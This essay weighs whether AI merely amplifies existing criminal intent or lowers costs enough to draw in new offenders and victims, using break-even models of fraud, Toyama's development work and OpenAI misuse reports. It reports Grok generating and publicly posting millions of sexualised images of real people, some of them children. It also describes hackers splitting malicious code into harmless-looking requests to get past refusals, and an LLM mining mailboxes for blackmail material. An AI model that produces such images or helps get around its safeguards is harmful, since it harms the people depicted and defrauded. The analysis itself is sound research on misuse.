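# Whether AI changes the cost of scams, propaganda and surveillance or only amplifies existing intent

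## Two claims about AI and abuse

Fraud, propaganda and surveillance all take work. A swindler has to find victims and talk to them, a propaganda office has to write in its audience's language, and a secret police force needs people to listen to wiretaps. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of this work very cheaply, and people who study the subject disagree about the effect. Some hold that AI only extends the reach of people who already intended to cheat, manipulate or watch others. Others hold that a large enough fall in cost changes who commits these abuses and who is targeted, and leads to abuses that nobody would have attempted before. If AI only makes existing offenders busier, the police should concentrate on them. If lower costs draw in new offenders, governments and companies have reason to raise those costs again.

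### The terms of the argument

A person with *intent* has an aim and is already acting on it or looking for a way to, like a shoplifter who enters a shop with a foil-lined bag. *Latent intent* is a willingness that shows only when the act becomes easy or cheap, as when an otherwise honest customer keeps twenty pounds too much in change. *Capability* is the ability to do something, whether or not one wants to. For example, a locksmith could open every door in the street but has no wish to.

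*Fixed cost* is what someone must spend before producing the first unit, such as the price of a photocopier. *Marginal cost* is the cost of one more unit, such as the paper and toner for another copy. A *bottleneck* is the stage that limits an operation's total output, even if the other stages become cheaper. For example, a restaurant with a fast ordering app and one cook can serve only as many dinners as the cook can make.

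Much of the recent argument concerns *large language models* (LLMs), which interpret and produce text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. An *open-weight model* is a model whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Commercial models refuse obviously malicious requests, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), while open-weight models that somebody has retrained without safety training refuse nothing.

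### The amplification view

The *amplification view* is the claim that AI multiplies the reach of intentions people already have and does not itself create abuse. The legal scholar Persily (2024) writes in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* that AI helps good and bad actors alike "to achieve the same goals they have always had". The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama makes the same claim about technology in general and calls it the "law of amplification", which Newport quotes in *Technology alone won't make you better at what you do*.

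The best argument that AI only amplifies existing intent is that writing was not what limited abuse before AI. Writing a lying email was never hard, and most people who could write one did not. A working fraud also needs people willing to run it, accounts that can receive the money and some way of reaching victims, and more text provides none of these. Propaganda also depends on distribution. The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* argues that AI has made false material easier to create, while the channels that distribute it have changed little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes how offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. They still have to obtain and maintain those tools. On this reasoning, the same offenders should do more of what they did before, until they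 reach the next bottleneck. That can still be serious, since a fraud ring that triples its output hurts more people.

### The cost view

The *cost view* is the claim that cheaper capability leads to abuse that would not have occurred at the old price. It draws on an economic theory of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. Some people become criminals, he argued, "because their benefits and costs differ" from other people's, not because their basic motives do. If he was right, latent intent may be common, and cost is one of the things that keep people from acting on it.

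Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply this kind of reasoning to criminals who break into computers for money. They write the value of an attack as:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and building the attack

The cost on the right is fixed, which protects people who use obscure software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to build than an attack on one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Suppose, with invented figures, that each victim yields one dollar. An attack on the popular program costs $500,000 to build and makes a profit of $9.5 million. An attack on the obscure one brings in $10,000, so even at a tenth of the building cost the criminal would lose $40,000, and he leaves those users alone. If an LLM cuts the building cost to $2,000, he would make $8,000,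 so he attacks them even though his intent hasn't changed.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that LLMs could let attackers tailor attacks to many people at once. Because tailoring takes human time, attackers have had to choose between using one crude method on millions of people and working carefully on a single rich target. To test whether an LLM could remove that choice, they gave one the Enron emails, about half a million messages from 150 employees of the collapsed energy company. Without human help, it found evidence that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which could be used for blackmail. Today's ransomware locks every victim's files and demands payment for their return. A program that could read the files might instead find what each victim would pay most to keep secret.

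The experiment also shows that whether an LLM search is cheap depends on what it is compared with. A conventional scanning tool searched the whole collection for passwords and similar secrets for about $1.50, whereas the cheapest LLM services cost $60 to $100. The LLM found about twice as many passwords, with fewer false alarms. The authors conceded in 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely. They based their argument on falling prices and limited it to offenders short of money and time. In their judgement, states that mount sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they need, so a lack of change in state hacking would be weak evidence against the cost view.

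### Where the two views agree

Nobody in this debate denies that AI has made some tasks cheaper. In 2023, IBM compared how a model and a human team wrote a phishing email, a message meant to trick its reader into giving up money or information. The model took about five minutes and the team took sixteen hours, and readers clicked at similar rates, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which cites the comparison. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one phishing email tailored to its recipient at between $0.002 and $0.004.

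Persily himself writes that AI lowers costs. One of his examples is a foreign intelligence service whose staff's poor command of the language had hampered its election meddling. Another, which is legitimate, is a candidate who cannot afford advertisements but can use AI to compete against a well-funded incumbent. Both claims hold for the candidate, because AI amplifies his existing goal of winning and lets him run a campaign he could not have afforded before.

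The two views disagree about latent intent. The amplification view is testable only if it means that AI serves intentions people were already acting on or trying to act on. If latent intent also counts, a defender can always say that a newcomer to fraud must have had the intent already, and no evidence could count against the view. The cost view adds that cost alone was holding back other people and other possible acts.

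### The 2018 forecast

The question predates ChatGPT. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues drew on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford to forecast how people might deliberately misuse AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. They expected that, unless defences kept up, AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks.

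They derived the expansion mainly from two properties. They call an AI system *efficient* if, once trained, it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and *scalable* if more computing power or more copies of the system let it complete many more instances of the task. Facial recognition is both, because once the system exists, its owner can run it on many camera feeds for much less than the wages of human analysts. Efficiency lets people carry out attacks they could not previously afford, and scalability lets those who could already afford them attack far more often. Together, these properties make it worthwhile to attack targets that were not worth the effort before.

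The new threats in the paper were tasks that people cannot practically do by hand, such as imitating a particular person's voice or steering every drone in a swarm, and attacks on the AI systems that defenders use. The paper also predicted that the character of attacks would change. They would be more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and would exploit weaknesses in AI systems more often. Its main example was spear phishing, which is tailored to the victim and works better than generic phishing but takes skilled labour. Automation would reduce the labour needed, and the attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

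They also argue, independently of price, that AI can put distance between an offender and the person he harms, and can make him harder to identify. Someone who feels less empathy and less fear of exposure may be more willing to act. If so, AI would change intent itself, which the amplification view does not allow for. Their evidence was indirect. They inferred that greater distance could have a large effect on attackers from the fact that military drone operators, who still watch the people they kill, frequently develop post-traumatic stress.

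*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the earlier forecast that AI can create new kinds of misuse as well as intensify existing ones. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) applies it to propaganda, predicting more propagandists, of more kinds, lower costs for familiar tactics, and some new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with their targets one at a time.

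### Four tests

These forecasts suggest four places to look for a difference between the views.

| Test | Amplification view | Cost view |
|---|---|---|
| New offenders | The same people and groups, working faster | People who had stayed out because of the skill, time or money required |
| New kinds of victim | More victims of the familiar kinds | People and firms that used to be worth too little to attack |
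| New kinds of act | Familiar schemes, better executed | Schemes that nobody ran at the old price |
| More total harm | An increase only as large as existing offenders can produce before they hit a bottleneck | A larger increase, because new offenders, victims and acts add to it |

New offenders would be the most direct evidence for the cost view, provided that researchers can distinguish them from existing offenders who have switched crimes. A burglar who turns to online fraud because houses have better locks, for example, was already an offender. Criminologists call this switch *displacement*.

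Evidence about victims is harder to interpret, because amplifying a gang's intent also means helping it reach more people. If a gang that had always wanted to rob foreign pensioners gets a machine translator, either side can cite the case as evidence. The cost view has better support when a gang starts targeting people it could always have reached but had ignored because they had too little to take.

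Whether AI creates new kinds of abuse depends largely on how narrowly each kind is defined. A phishing email with better grammar is an old act. Blackmail based on an automated reading of a stranger's entire mailbox is harder to classify. Blackmail is ancient, and a detective could have read the mailbox by hand, but nobody would have paid one to do it to a million ordinary people. On the cost view, the ability to do it at that scale is the relevant novelty, even though the law has recognised the offence for centuries.

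Total harm alone is the least decisive test. It could rise under either view, so the size and source of the increase matter more than whether there is one. Flat losses would not refute the cost view either, because potential victims have cheap AI tools too. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams.

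### Why AI use by offenders settles nothing

The frequent reports that criminals and propagandists are using more AI don't favour either claim over the other, though readers easily take them as support for one. An observation favours a claim over its rival only if it is more likely under that claim, and both claims make it nearly certain that offenders will pick up a cheaper tool.

How offenders use AI is more informative. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, after OpenAI had disrupted more than forty networks, that offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain novel offensive capability from the company's models. This favours the amplification view on the test of new kinds of act. It leaves the test of new offenders open, because the cost view predicts newcomers who can run an old playbook for the first time now that a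 model can write the English for them. OpenAI also sees only the use that passes through its own service. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves, and OpenAI has no logs of those.

The amount of AI use also does not track the amount of harm. One scam centre that OpenAI banned, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to write fraudulent content and also to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory beds. The two operations in the June 2026 report, both probably Chinese, generated batches of comments and cartoons for American audiences, some of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no observable engagement.

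## The argument that technology only amplifies existing intent

The amplification view is older than generative AI, and its fullest statement comes from work on poverty. In 2004 Kentaro Toyama, then a computer-vision researcher at Microsoft, moved to Bangalore to help start the company's Indian laboratory. Over five years he supervised or worked on about fifty projects that used computers, phones and internet connections to try to improve schools, clinics and farms in poor communities. He told Bergstein (2015), in *Putting Technology in Its Place*, that very few worked well enough to expand. His book *Geek Heresy* (2015) explains the failures by the law of amplification.

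### What Toyama saw in India

The failures usually had little to do with the machines. Officials often called teachers out of class to do other government work, a problem computers didn't solve. Rural clinics were in such poor condition that a laptop for consulting distant doctors changed them only superficially. According to Feedback Labs' *Is Technology a Bridge or a Jack?*, upper-caste boys took over the computers in schools, and researchers at the laboratory responded by building a computer with several mice.

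*Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (Toyama, 2011) describes the same pattern in telecentres, which are internet cafés that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages. One paper suggested that telecentres could double village incomes. There were successes, such as a farmer who saved his okra crop after a video call with an agricultural expert. But the main customers were young men who came to play games and watch films and pornography. Most telecentres could not cover running costs of about $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. The best predictor of success was a capable person who cared about the place.

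One project that worked, Digital Green, showed farmers videos of other farmers explaining their methods. India already had agricultural advisers whom villagers trusted, and the project trained people to stop the video and start a discussion. Many of the farmers had seen farming programmes on television at home without changing how they farmed. Toyama told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the organisation running a project decided the result, because good organisations succeeded and dysfunctional ones failed however good the technology was.

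### The law of amplification

Toyama concluded that technology multiplies what people already want and are able to do. Many of his colleagues had assumed that it adds something of its own. In an invented example, a good school teaches 80 units of material a year and a weak one teaches 20. If computers add 10 units to each, the gap between the schools stays at 60. If computers multiply each school's teaching by 1.25, a school that teaches nothing gains nothing, the weak school rises to 25 and the good one to 100, so the gap grows to 75. Toyama also wrote, in an article that Picciano quotes, that technology "can cause outright harm" in a dysfunctional school.

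He gives three reasons why the gap widens. Richer people can get more technology, they can do more with it, and they often want different things from it. To isolate the second reason, he imagines giving a university researcher and a poor farmer the same computer and a day to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, because she has the education, the contacts and the confidence.

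The law also covers desires that people have not acted on. Toyama agrees with the gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people, insofar as violence requires human intent. Opponents reply that guns magnify "latent hurtful intent" that would otherwise have stayed muted. He thinks both sides are right, because a gun amplifies whatever intent is already there, including intent that nobody has seen yet. Latent desire still worries him, and he told Hindi (2026), in *Are we doomed by AI?*, that "getting everything we want is not a good thing".

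Toyama's law is broader than the claim that AI helps only people who were already trying to do harm. It would also cover a man who had never thought seriously about fraud until a chatbot made it easy, provided he already had some willingness to commit it.

### The argument applied to AI

Toyama applies the law to AI in *Toyama* (2023), a news item from the University of Michigan School of Information, where he calls AI "no exception". ChatGPT helps honest writers find ideas and helps bad students cheat. Face recognition helps careful police forces catch suspects and leads sloppy ones to arrest innocent people. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about disinformation.

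For fraud, propaganda and spying, the argument runs as follows:

1. The intent exists before the tool. Someone who uses AI to cheat people already wanted to cheat them.
2. The tool adds reach and not aims. It helps him cheat more people, or cheat them faster.
3. The remedy therefore lies with people and institutions, such as the police, the courts and the banks, and not with the tool.

The best evidence for the first two steps is an October 2025 report by Nimmo and colleagues, which describes offenders adding AI to their old methods. Scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. One network, probably in Cambodia, asked it for biographies of invented investment experts, then pasted in messages from targets and asked for replies in character. Another invited people to a WhatsApp group where an invented expert and several invented investors discussed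 their trades. It had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block. Swindlers used fake experts and planted enthusiasts long before computers.

Most of the victims in the report were also of a familiar kind. A group that was very probably in Nigeria asked how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with advertisements, and wealthy people have long attracted swindlers. ChatGPT refused to write openly malicious programs for hackers, so they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that the hackers had learned anything unavailable from public sources.

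That last finding is weaker evidence against the cost view than it seems. A public manual is free to read, but learning to use it may take months, and many people who could have learned never did. The report also describes how some of the hackers made fewer language mistakes, finished routine programming faster and made quicker repairs when something broke. These are the kinds of savings in time and skill that the cost view is about.

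OpenAI's investigators also see only part of each operation. They can read what a user typed and what the model answered, but they generally cannot confirm what happens next. One user, probably with links to a Chinese government entity, asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built it. Other users moved between companies' models, and OpenAI could not always identify which models they had used.

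The investigators search for patterns of behaviour across many requests, because a swindler's request for a translation looks like anyone else's. This method probably makes a gang that works every day easier to catch than an accountant who tries one fraud and stops. If AI were drawing in many such beginners, a report of this kind could easily omit them.

One case in the report also counts against Toyama's claim that technology cannot make up for missing ability. A Russian operation used ChatGPT to turn Russian texts into scripts for French-language videos about Africa. A caption in one video had a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, which suggests that nobody who knew French had checked it and that the operators were publishing in a language they could not read. A language model can do the reading and writing for its user, which a telecentre computer could not do for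 a villager who could not read its menus. The operation may not have worked well, though, since its main account on X had 172 followers.

### Whether tools are neutral

The claim that technology only amplifies existing intent belongs to an older philosophical dispute over the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that technology is in itself neither good nor bad. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates the thesis with a knife, which one person uses to commit murder and another uses to peel an apple for someone who is starving. He notes that philosophers of technology now widely reject the thesis. Morrow (2013) writes in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* that many scientists and engineers still hold it, and he sets out to refute the strictest version he can formulate.

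In that version, an invention can do more harm than good only if some of its users have vicious preferences or if decent users act in ignorance. A preference is vicious if we could rightly condemn a person merely for having it, such as a wish to see innocent people suffer. The argument is that an invention does nothing until people use it or react to its possible use. The fault for a bad result therefore lies either in what a user wanted, if he knew the result would be bad and went ahead, or in his ignorance, if he didn't know.

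Morrow replies that decent, well-informed people can still do harm because an invention has changed what their options cost. He counts time, effort and emotional strain as costs, along with money. His example is Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. She would enjoy a Broadway show more than one at her local theatre, but Broadway takes nine hours including travel and the local theatre takes three, so she stays local. When a fast train cuts the journey to one hour each way, she starts going to Broadway, although her tastes have not changed and nobody has forced or manipulated her.

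The same reasoning can lead to a bad result. Industrial boats let crews empty a large fishery, which they could hardly do with traditional boats. Each crew knows that the others will take any fish it leaves. They all therefore keep fishing until too little is left for anyone, even though none of them wanted that result and all of them may have foreseen it.

A defender of neutrality can answer that the crews were selfish and that selfishness is a vice. Morrow thinks ordinary self-interest does not deserve condemnation. He argues that even if it did, nearly everyone has it, so the thesis would be true only in a world of saints. He compares the defender to someone who says that the trouble with a poisonous insecticide is that people are susceptible to poison.

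Toyama and Morrow agree that people who could have used television to learn chose entertainment. Toyama sees this as technology amplifying a preference people already had. Morrow emphasises that many viewers gave up music, sport and community meetings that would have been better for them in the long run. Both can be right, because people with the same preferences can behave differently when their options change.

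Morrow's fishing crews are poor stand-ins for fraudsters, though. Wanting to rob a pensioner is vicious by any standard, so his main argument leaves the thesis intact for most of the abuse at issue here. A suggestion near the end of his paper is more useful. Most people, he proposes, have a real but limited aversion to doing wrong, which economists could model as a penalty:

appeal of the act = gain − cost − penalty from conscience

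Suppose, with invented figures, that a man would gain 10 from a fraud, but the work and risk subtract 8 and his conscience subtracts 5. The total is −3, so he stays honest. If AI reduces the work and risk to 2, the total becomes +3 and he commits the fraud, although his greed and conscience have not changed. His neighbour, whose conscience subtracts 9, still refuses. How much crime such a tool produces therefore depends on how many people were already close to offending, and no theory can supply that number. Criminologists who study opportunity have looked for such effects in ordinary crime.

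On this model, the man is entirely to blame for his fraud, as the neutrality thesis requires, but he would not have committed it when fraud was harder. The thesis is about who deserves blame, so it gives no reason to expect the number of frauds to stay the same when fraud gets easier.

Sarkar (2024) raises a deeper objection in *Intention Is All You Need*, that AI can change the aims themselves. He cites several studies in which generative AI made people's intentions more alike, and concludes that it is not a neutral vehicle for them. He focuses mainly on people who use AI to turn ideas into software. The finding weakens the assumption that people's aims are fixed before they use AI, but it doesn't show that AI makes those aims dishonest.

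### Whether the remedy lies only with people

Even if intent comes first and AI adds only reach, it would not follow that governments should leave AI alone. If harm is intent multiplied by technology, reducing either one reduces the harm, so limiting the technology can help even when people's intent can't be changed.

Toyama's remarks on his own experiments show the flaw in this argument. His laboratory sometimes compared a group that received a technology with one that did not, and found that the group with the technology did better. He told Bergstein that it would be a mistake to credit the technology, because the result depended on the partners and local staff his team had chosen. But if the partners and staff had been enough by themselves, the technology would have made no difference. When a result needs both, removing either one prevents it. This is true of fraud as well as farming.

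Toyama compares AI to nuclear power in the School of Information's *Challenges and opportunities for AI* (2023) and says that "we desperately need regulation". He advises against using technology to fix a harmful technology, and puts his hopes in law, culture and social norms instead. But a law that requires an AI company to block certain requests comes from an institution and works by changing the tool. The extra mice in Indian schools were also a design change, meant to address a problem that came from caste and sex.

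The argument is also difficult to extend from development projects to crime. A reply to Toyama in the Boston Review argued that the failure rate of such projects matters less than the size of the few successes, as it does in Silicon Valley. Something similar holds for abuse. If AI were useless to 95 out of 100 would-be scammers but made the other five very productive, the law of amplification would describe the outcome correctly, and the public would still be worse off.

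### What could count against the view

The broad version of the amplification view, which counts latent intent as existing intent, is hard to refute because the only evidence of latent intent is the act it is supposed to explain. A researcher could address this by measuring willingness in advance. She might ask people anonymously what they would do if a fraud were easy and safe, then see whether those who admitted to being tempted were the ones who later offended. If people who had shown no interest offended just as often, that would be evidence against even the broad version. Such a study would be hard to run because people lie about crime and few commit any in a given year.

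The narrow version of the argument, that AI helps only people who were already offending or trying to, is easier to test. It would be doubtful if many people took up a new tool after ignoring older ones that did the same job with more effort. A small fee or an extra step should also do little to stop people with a settled aim, because they will pay, wait or find another tool. If abuse falls sharply after such a change and does not reappear elsewhere, many of the people involved had no settled aim.

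Toyama's claim that technology multiplies ability can also be tested by comparing how much novices and experts gain from AI. If the claim holds, an expert forger should gain more than a novice does. A larger gain for the novice would mean that AI supplies skill as well as multiplying it.

### The Grok images

Events on X in the winter of 2025–26 come close to such a test. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owns X. SpaceDaily reported that a new editing feature let users alter pictures of real people with short instructions such as "put her in a bikini". Users could send the request to Grok's public account, which then posted the result publicly.

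On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting that day, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 to estimate that there were about three million sexualised images of men, women and children, including some 23,000 of children.

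The group's definition of a sexualized image included people in swimwear or underwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish who had consented. So some of the pictures were probably jokes among friends, or pictures that people had requested of themselves. Many plainly were not, and women wrote on X that they had never given permission and wanted the images deleted.

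Those who argue that Grok only amplified existing intent point out that people had been making fake sexual images of real people for years. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such images, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. They also note that a user had to request each picture Grok made.

But anyone determined to make such pictures already had other tools. Output rose fourteenfold within days, and people's characters do not change that fast. The pictures had become easier to make, because users no longer had to find a special website or learn anything. Musk's post and seeing others join in may also have made the act seem more acceptable, which in Morrow's model would reduce the penalty from conscience. Because the feature was new when Musk posted, the daily totals cannot show how much of the rise came from ease of use and how much from greater acceptance.

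The act itself also changed, because requesting a fake picture on X published it in the same step, where the woman in the picture could find it under her own post. Someone who made one with an older tool had to decide separately whether to show it to anyone.

On 8 January X limited image requests to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell significantly. Someone determined to make them could have paid, so the fall suggests that many users were not that determined. X blocked more requests on 14 January, but Grok's separate app reportedly went on undressing people in photographs (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Some users may have moved to the app, where outsiders could not count the images.

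Grok most likely exposed a willingness that many people already had and turned it into conduct that mostly would not have happened otherwise. That fits Toyama's broad law and counts against the narrow version. But the evidence is incomplete because both estimates count pictures, not the people who asked for them. A few thousand obsessive users making hundreds of images each would support the narrow version much better than a million people trying it once. X's records of which accounts made the requests could show which happened.

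## How a lower cost changes who attacks and who is attacked

Unlike a Grok user who wanted a fake picture, a professional scammer needs to make money from his work, so he must decide which people are worth his effort. A simple inequality describes that decision and shows how a fall in cost can change who gets attacked even if nobody's intentions change.

### The break-even condition

Let *q* be the chance that a person pays, *V* the amount she hands over if she does, and *c* the cost of approaching her. If the swindler approaches many people like her, he takes in q × V per person on average and spends c on each. He therefore approaches her only if

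q × V > c

Under the *break-even condition*, a scammer contacts someone only if the payment he expects is more than the cost of doing so. A person with a 1% chance of paying $500 is worth $5 to him on average, so he writes to her if that costs $4 but not if it costs $6.

Suppose a town has 100,000 people. The expected take (q × V) is $10 from each of 1,000 people, $1 from each of 9,000, and 10 cents from each of the other 90,000. The swindler's greed stays the same, and only the cost of an approach changes.

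| Cost of one approach | People worth approaching | Takings | Spent on approaches | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| $0.50 | 10,000 | $19,000 | $5,000 | $14,000 |
| $0.05 | 100,000 | $28,000 | $5,000 | $23,000 |

Scammers make a hundred times as many approaches but take only 2.8 times as much money, because each fall in cost adds targets who have less money or are less likely to hand it over. Measuring fraud by counting scam messages would therefore greatly overestimate the growth in losses.

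The number of victims depends on q, the chance that a person falls for the scam, and V, the amount that person then loses. Suppose the $10 people have a 1% chance of losing $1,000, the $1 people a 0.5% chance of losing $200, and the 10-cent people a 0.1% chance of losing $100. The swindler then has 10 victims at the highest cost, 55 at the middle one and 145 at the lowest. The average loss per victim falls from $1,000 at the highest cost to about $190 at the lowest.

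The swindler could have written to the 90,000 all along, so his change of targets is the kind that favours the cost view.

### Why scammers told implausible stories

The swindler in the example knows what each person is worth to him. Real ones have to guess, and Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out what follows from that. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, assumed that some people are viable targets, who pay if someone attacks them, and that the rest yield nothing. If *d* is the viable share of the population, *G* the net gain from a viable target and *C* the cost of attacking anyone, then attacking everybody is profitable only if

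d > C / (G + C)

This is the break-even condition with different symbols, since d is the average chance of payment and G + C is what a victim pays. If one person in 100 is viable, the net gain from a successful attack must be more than 99 times the cost of an attack. If attacks cost nothing, as is roughly the case for spammers, one viable person is enough to make a profit.

An attacker who cannot afford to attack everybody has to pick likely victims, and he makes mistakes. Herley considered an attacker who can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable and the gain is nine times the cost, he does best by attacking about 82% of the viable people. If only one in 100 is viable, he does best by attacking 34% of them, because reaching the rest would mean attacking too many people who never pay. A tenfold fall in the number of viable people therefore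 cuts the number of victims about 24-fold.

If an attack costs a tenth as much, but the viable share stays at one in 100 and each victim pays the same amount, the same formula gives a best strategy that again reaches 82% of the viable people. The attacker also attacks 18% of everyone else, up from 1.3%. In total, he attacks more than eleven times as many people and gets 2.4 times as many victims.

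Herley used the model to explain why scam emails that offer a share of a fortune in return for money up front so often mention Nigeria. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Nigeria was already notorious for this fraud, and the scammers could easily have claimed to be somewhere else, such as Switzerland.

In Herley's explanation, the first email costs a scammer almost nothing to send. Most of the work begins when someone answers and the scammer has to correspond with her, sometimes by phone. People who go along for a while and then back out waste the most time. The scammer cannot see who is gullible, so he tells a story that only very gullible people will answer. Herley argued that a more believable email would bring in more replies, and also more people who pay, but less profit. He inferred the scammers' motive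 from his model and the wording of the emails, so many scammers may simply have copied one another.

Scammers no longer have a reason to use an absurd story if an LLM can cheaply handle the correspondence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an absurd email brings 100 replies and 10 payments of $500, while a plausible one brings 1,000 replies and 20 payments of $500. If the correspondence costs $20 per reply, the absurd email makes a profit of $3,000 and the plausible one loses $10,000. If an LLM does it for 50 cents per reply, the absurd email makes $4,950 and the plausible one $9,500.

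Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted this change in *LLMs and Phishing*. They wrote that the labour of persuading people who had already replied limited human-run scams, and that many more people would fall for a subtle, adaptable scammer than for one posing as a Nigerian prince. That labour has since become very cheap, at least in simulation. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had language models play both swindler and victim in a delivery-fee scam, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment.

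If Herley was right about the motive, opening messages should become more believable as conversation gets cheaper, and scammers should spend more time on sceptical people. As one defence, he suggested wasting scammers' time with plausible targets who never pay, as hobbyists called scam-baiters already did by hand. This defence would also weaken, because an hour of pointless conversation costs a scammer much less if a program does the talking.

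### Targeted attacks that did not yet pay

Herley's model also helps explain why obscure software has been fairly safe. In one example, an attacker goes after 34% of viable targets when they all share one weakness. If the same targets are divided among 20 weaknesses, each needing its own attack, the attacker goes after only about 2% of them. Carlini and colleagues tested whether an LLM could make such small opportunities worth pursuing and found that, as of May 2025, it usually could not.

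Researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for security flaws in 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. The search cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the researchers' time. Companies with millions of users were paying an average of $501 for reports of the same type of flaw. At that rate per user, a flaw affecting 1,000 people would be worth about 50 cents at most.

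Blackmail was also too expensive. Only one of the models tested could reliably find the affair in the Enron emails, and running it on all 150 employees' mail would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 per employee. In another test, a model searched a million pictures from the web at about a cent each. It found 12 with real private financial information, so each one cost more than $800 to find.

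These costs depend on the price of models, which had been falling fast. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, cost less than a hundredth of what GPT-4 had cost at its launch in March 2023, and it was better at finding passwords in the Enron emails. Another fall of that size would cut the cost of searching a mailbox from $20 to 20 cents. To break even, a blackmailer who demanded $1,000 would then need one victim in 5,000 to pay, instead of one in 50.

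*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that carried out an entire ransomware attack for about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. Ransomware gangs had favoured prominent victims, and the average payout was above $2 million. The paper argues that automation makes it worth attacking smaller victims that gangs once considered unprofitable. However, the $0.70 covers only the model's fee, not a criminal's other expenses.

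### Fixed costs and new offenders

The break-even condition applies to someone already in the business. A newcomer also has to recover his fixed cost, such as the time it takes to learn the trade. In the imaginary town, a beginner who values that time at $10,000 stays out when an approach costs $4, because he could earn only $6,000. At 50 cents an approach he could earn $14,000, so he joins. If AI cut the learning time to $1,000 worth, he would join even at $4 an approach.

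Bad luck is another barrier to entry. Herley gives the example of an attacker who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. There is a 37% chance that his first 1,000 attempts all fail, at a cost of $20,000. Someone who starts with $10,000 will probably run out of money before his first success, even if the scheme would have paid off in the long run. At 20 cents an attempt, the same 1,000 failures would cost $200. An established gang could absorb the larger loss, so the fall in cost matters most to beginners.

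So far, evidence from hacker forums does not show a rush of beginners into cybercrime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground. They found little sign that AI was helping people overcome a lack of skill. Unskilled users got more out of ready-made attack scripts, which had circulated for years, than out of AI coding tools. Many newcomers also wanted the company of other hackers, which a chatbot replaces poorly, as much as they wanted the knowledge.

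This is good evidence that AI had not made it much easier to start hacking, partly because low-skilled hacking was already easy to start. It is weaker evidence about fraud, because the study did not focus on organised crime groups, and a shop assistant who starts cheating strangers with a chatbot's help has no reason to join a hacking forum.

### Costs that AI does not touch

An offender pays for every stage of an operation, and AI may cheapen only one. If that stage accounts for a share *s* of the total cost, and AI cuts the cost of the stage by a fraction *r*, then

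saving = s × r

Suppose writing is 10% of the cost of a fraud and AI makes the writing 90% cheaper. The swindler saves 9% of his total cost. Even if writing became free, approaching someone would still cost him $3.60 instead of $4. In the imaginary town, he would go on writing to the same 1,000 people.

Conversation makes up much more of the work in some frauds. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 87% of the workforce in romance-baiting operations handles the scripted text conversations. If these workers also made up 87% of the cost, making conversation free would cut the cost of a $4 approach to 52 cents. Scammers could then profit from approaching the people worth $1, but not the 90,000 people worth 10 cents. The share of staff is only a rough guide to the share of cost, especially where gangs force people to work.

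Some stages limit the number of crimes as well as adding to their cost. Herley observes that criminals can steal millions of passwords, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage *money mules*, people who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts. A gang whose mules can handle 50 payments a week can collect from at most 50 victims a week, however many its chatbots persuade. It could use the chatbots to find richer victims, so its takings might rise while its number of victims stayed the same.

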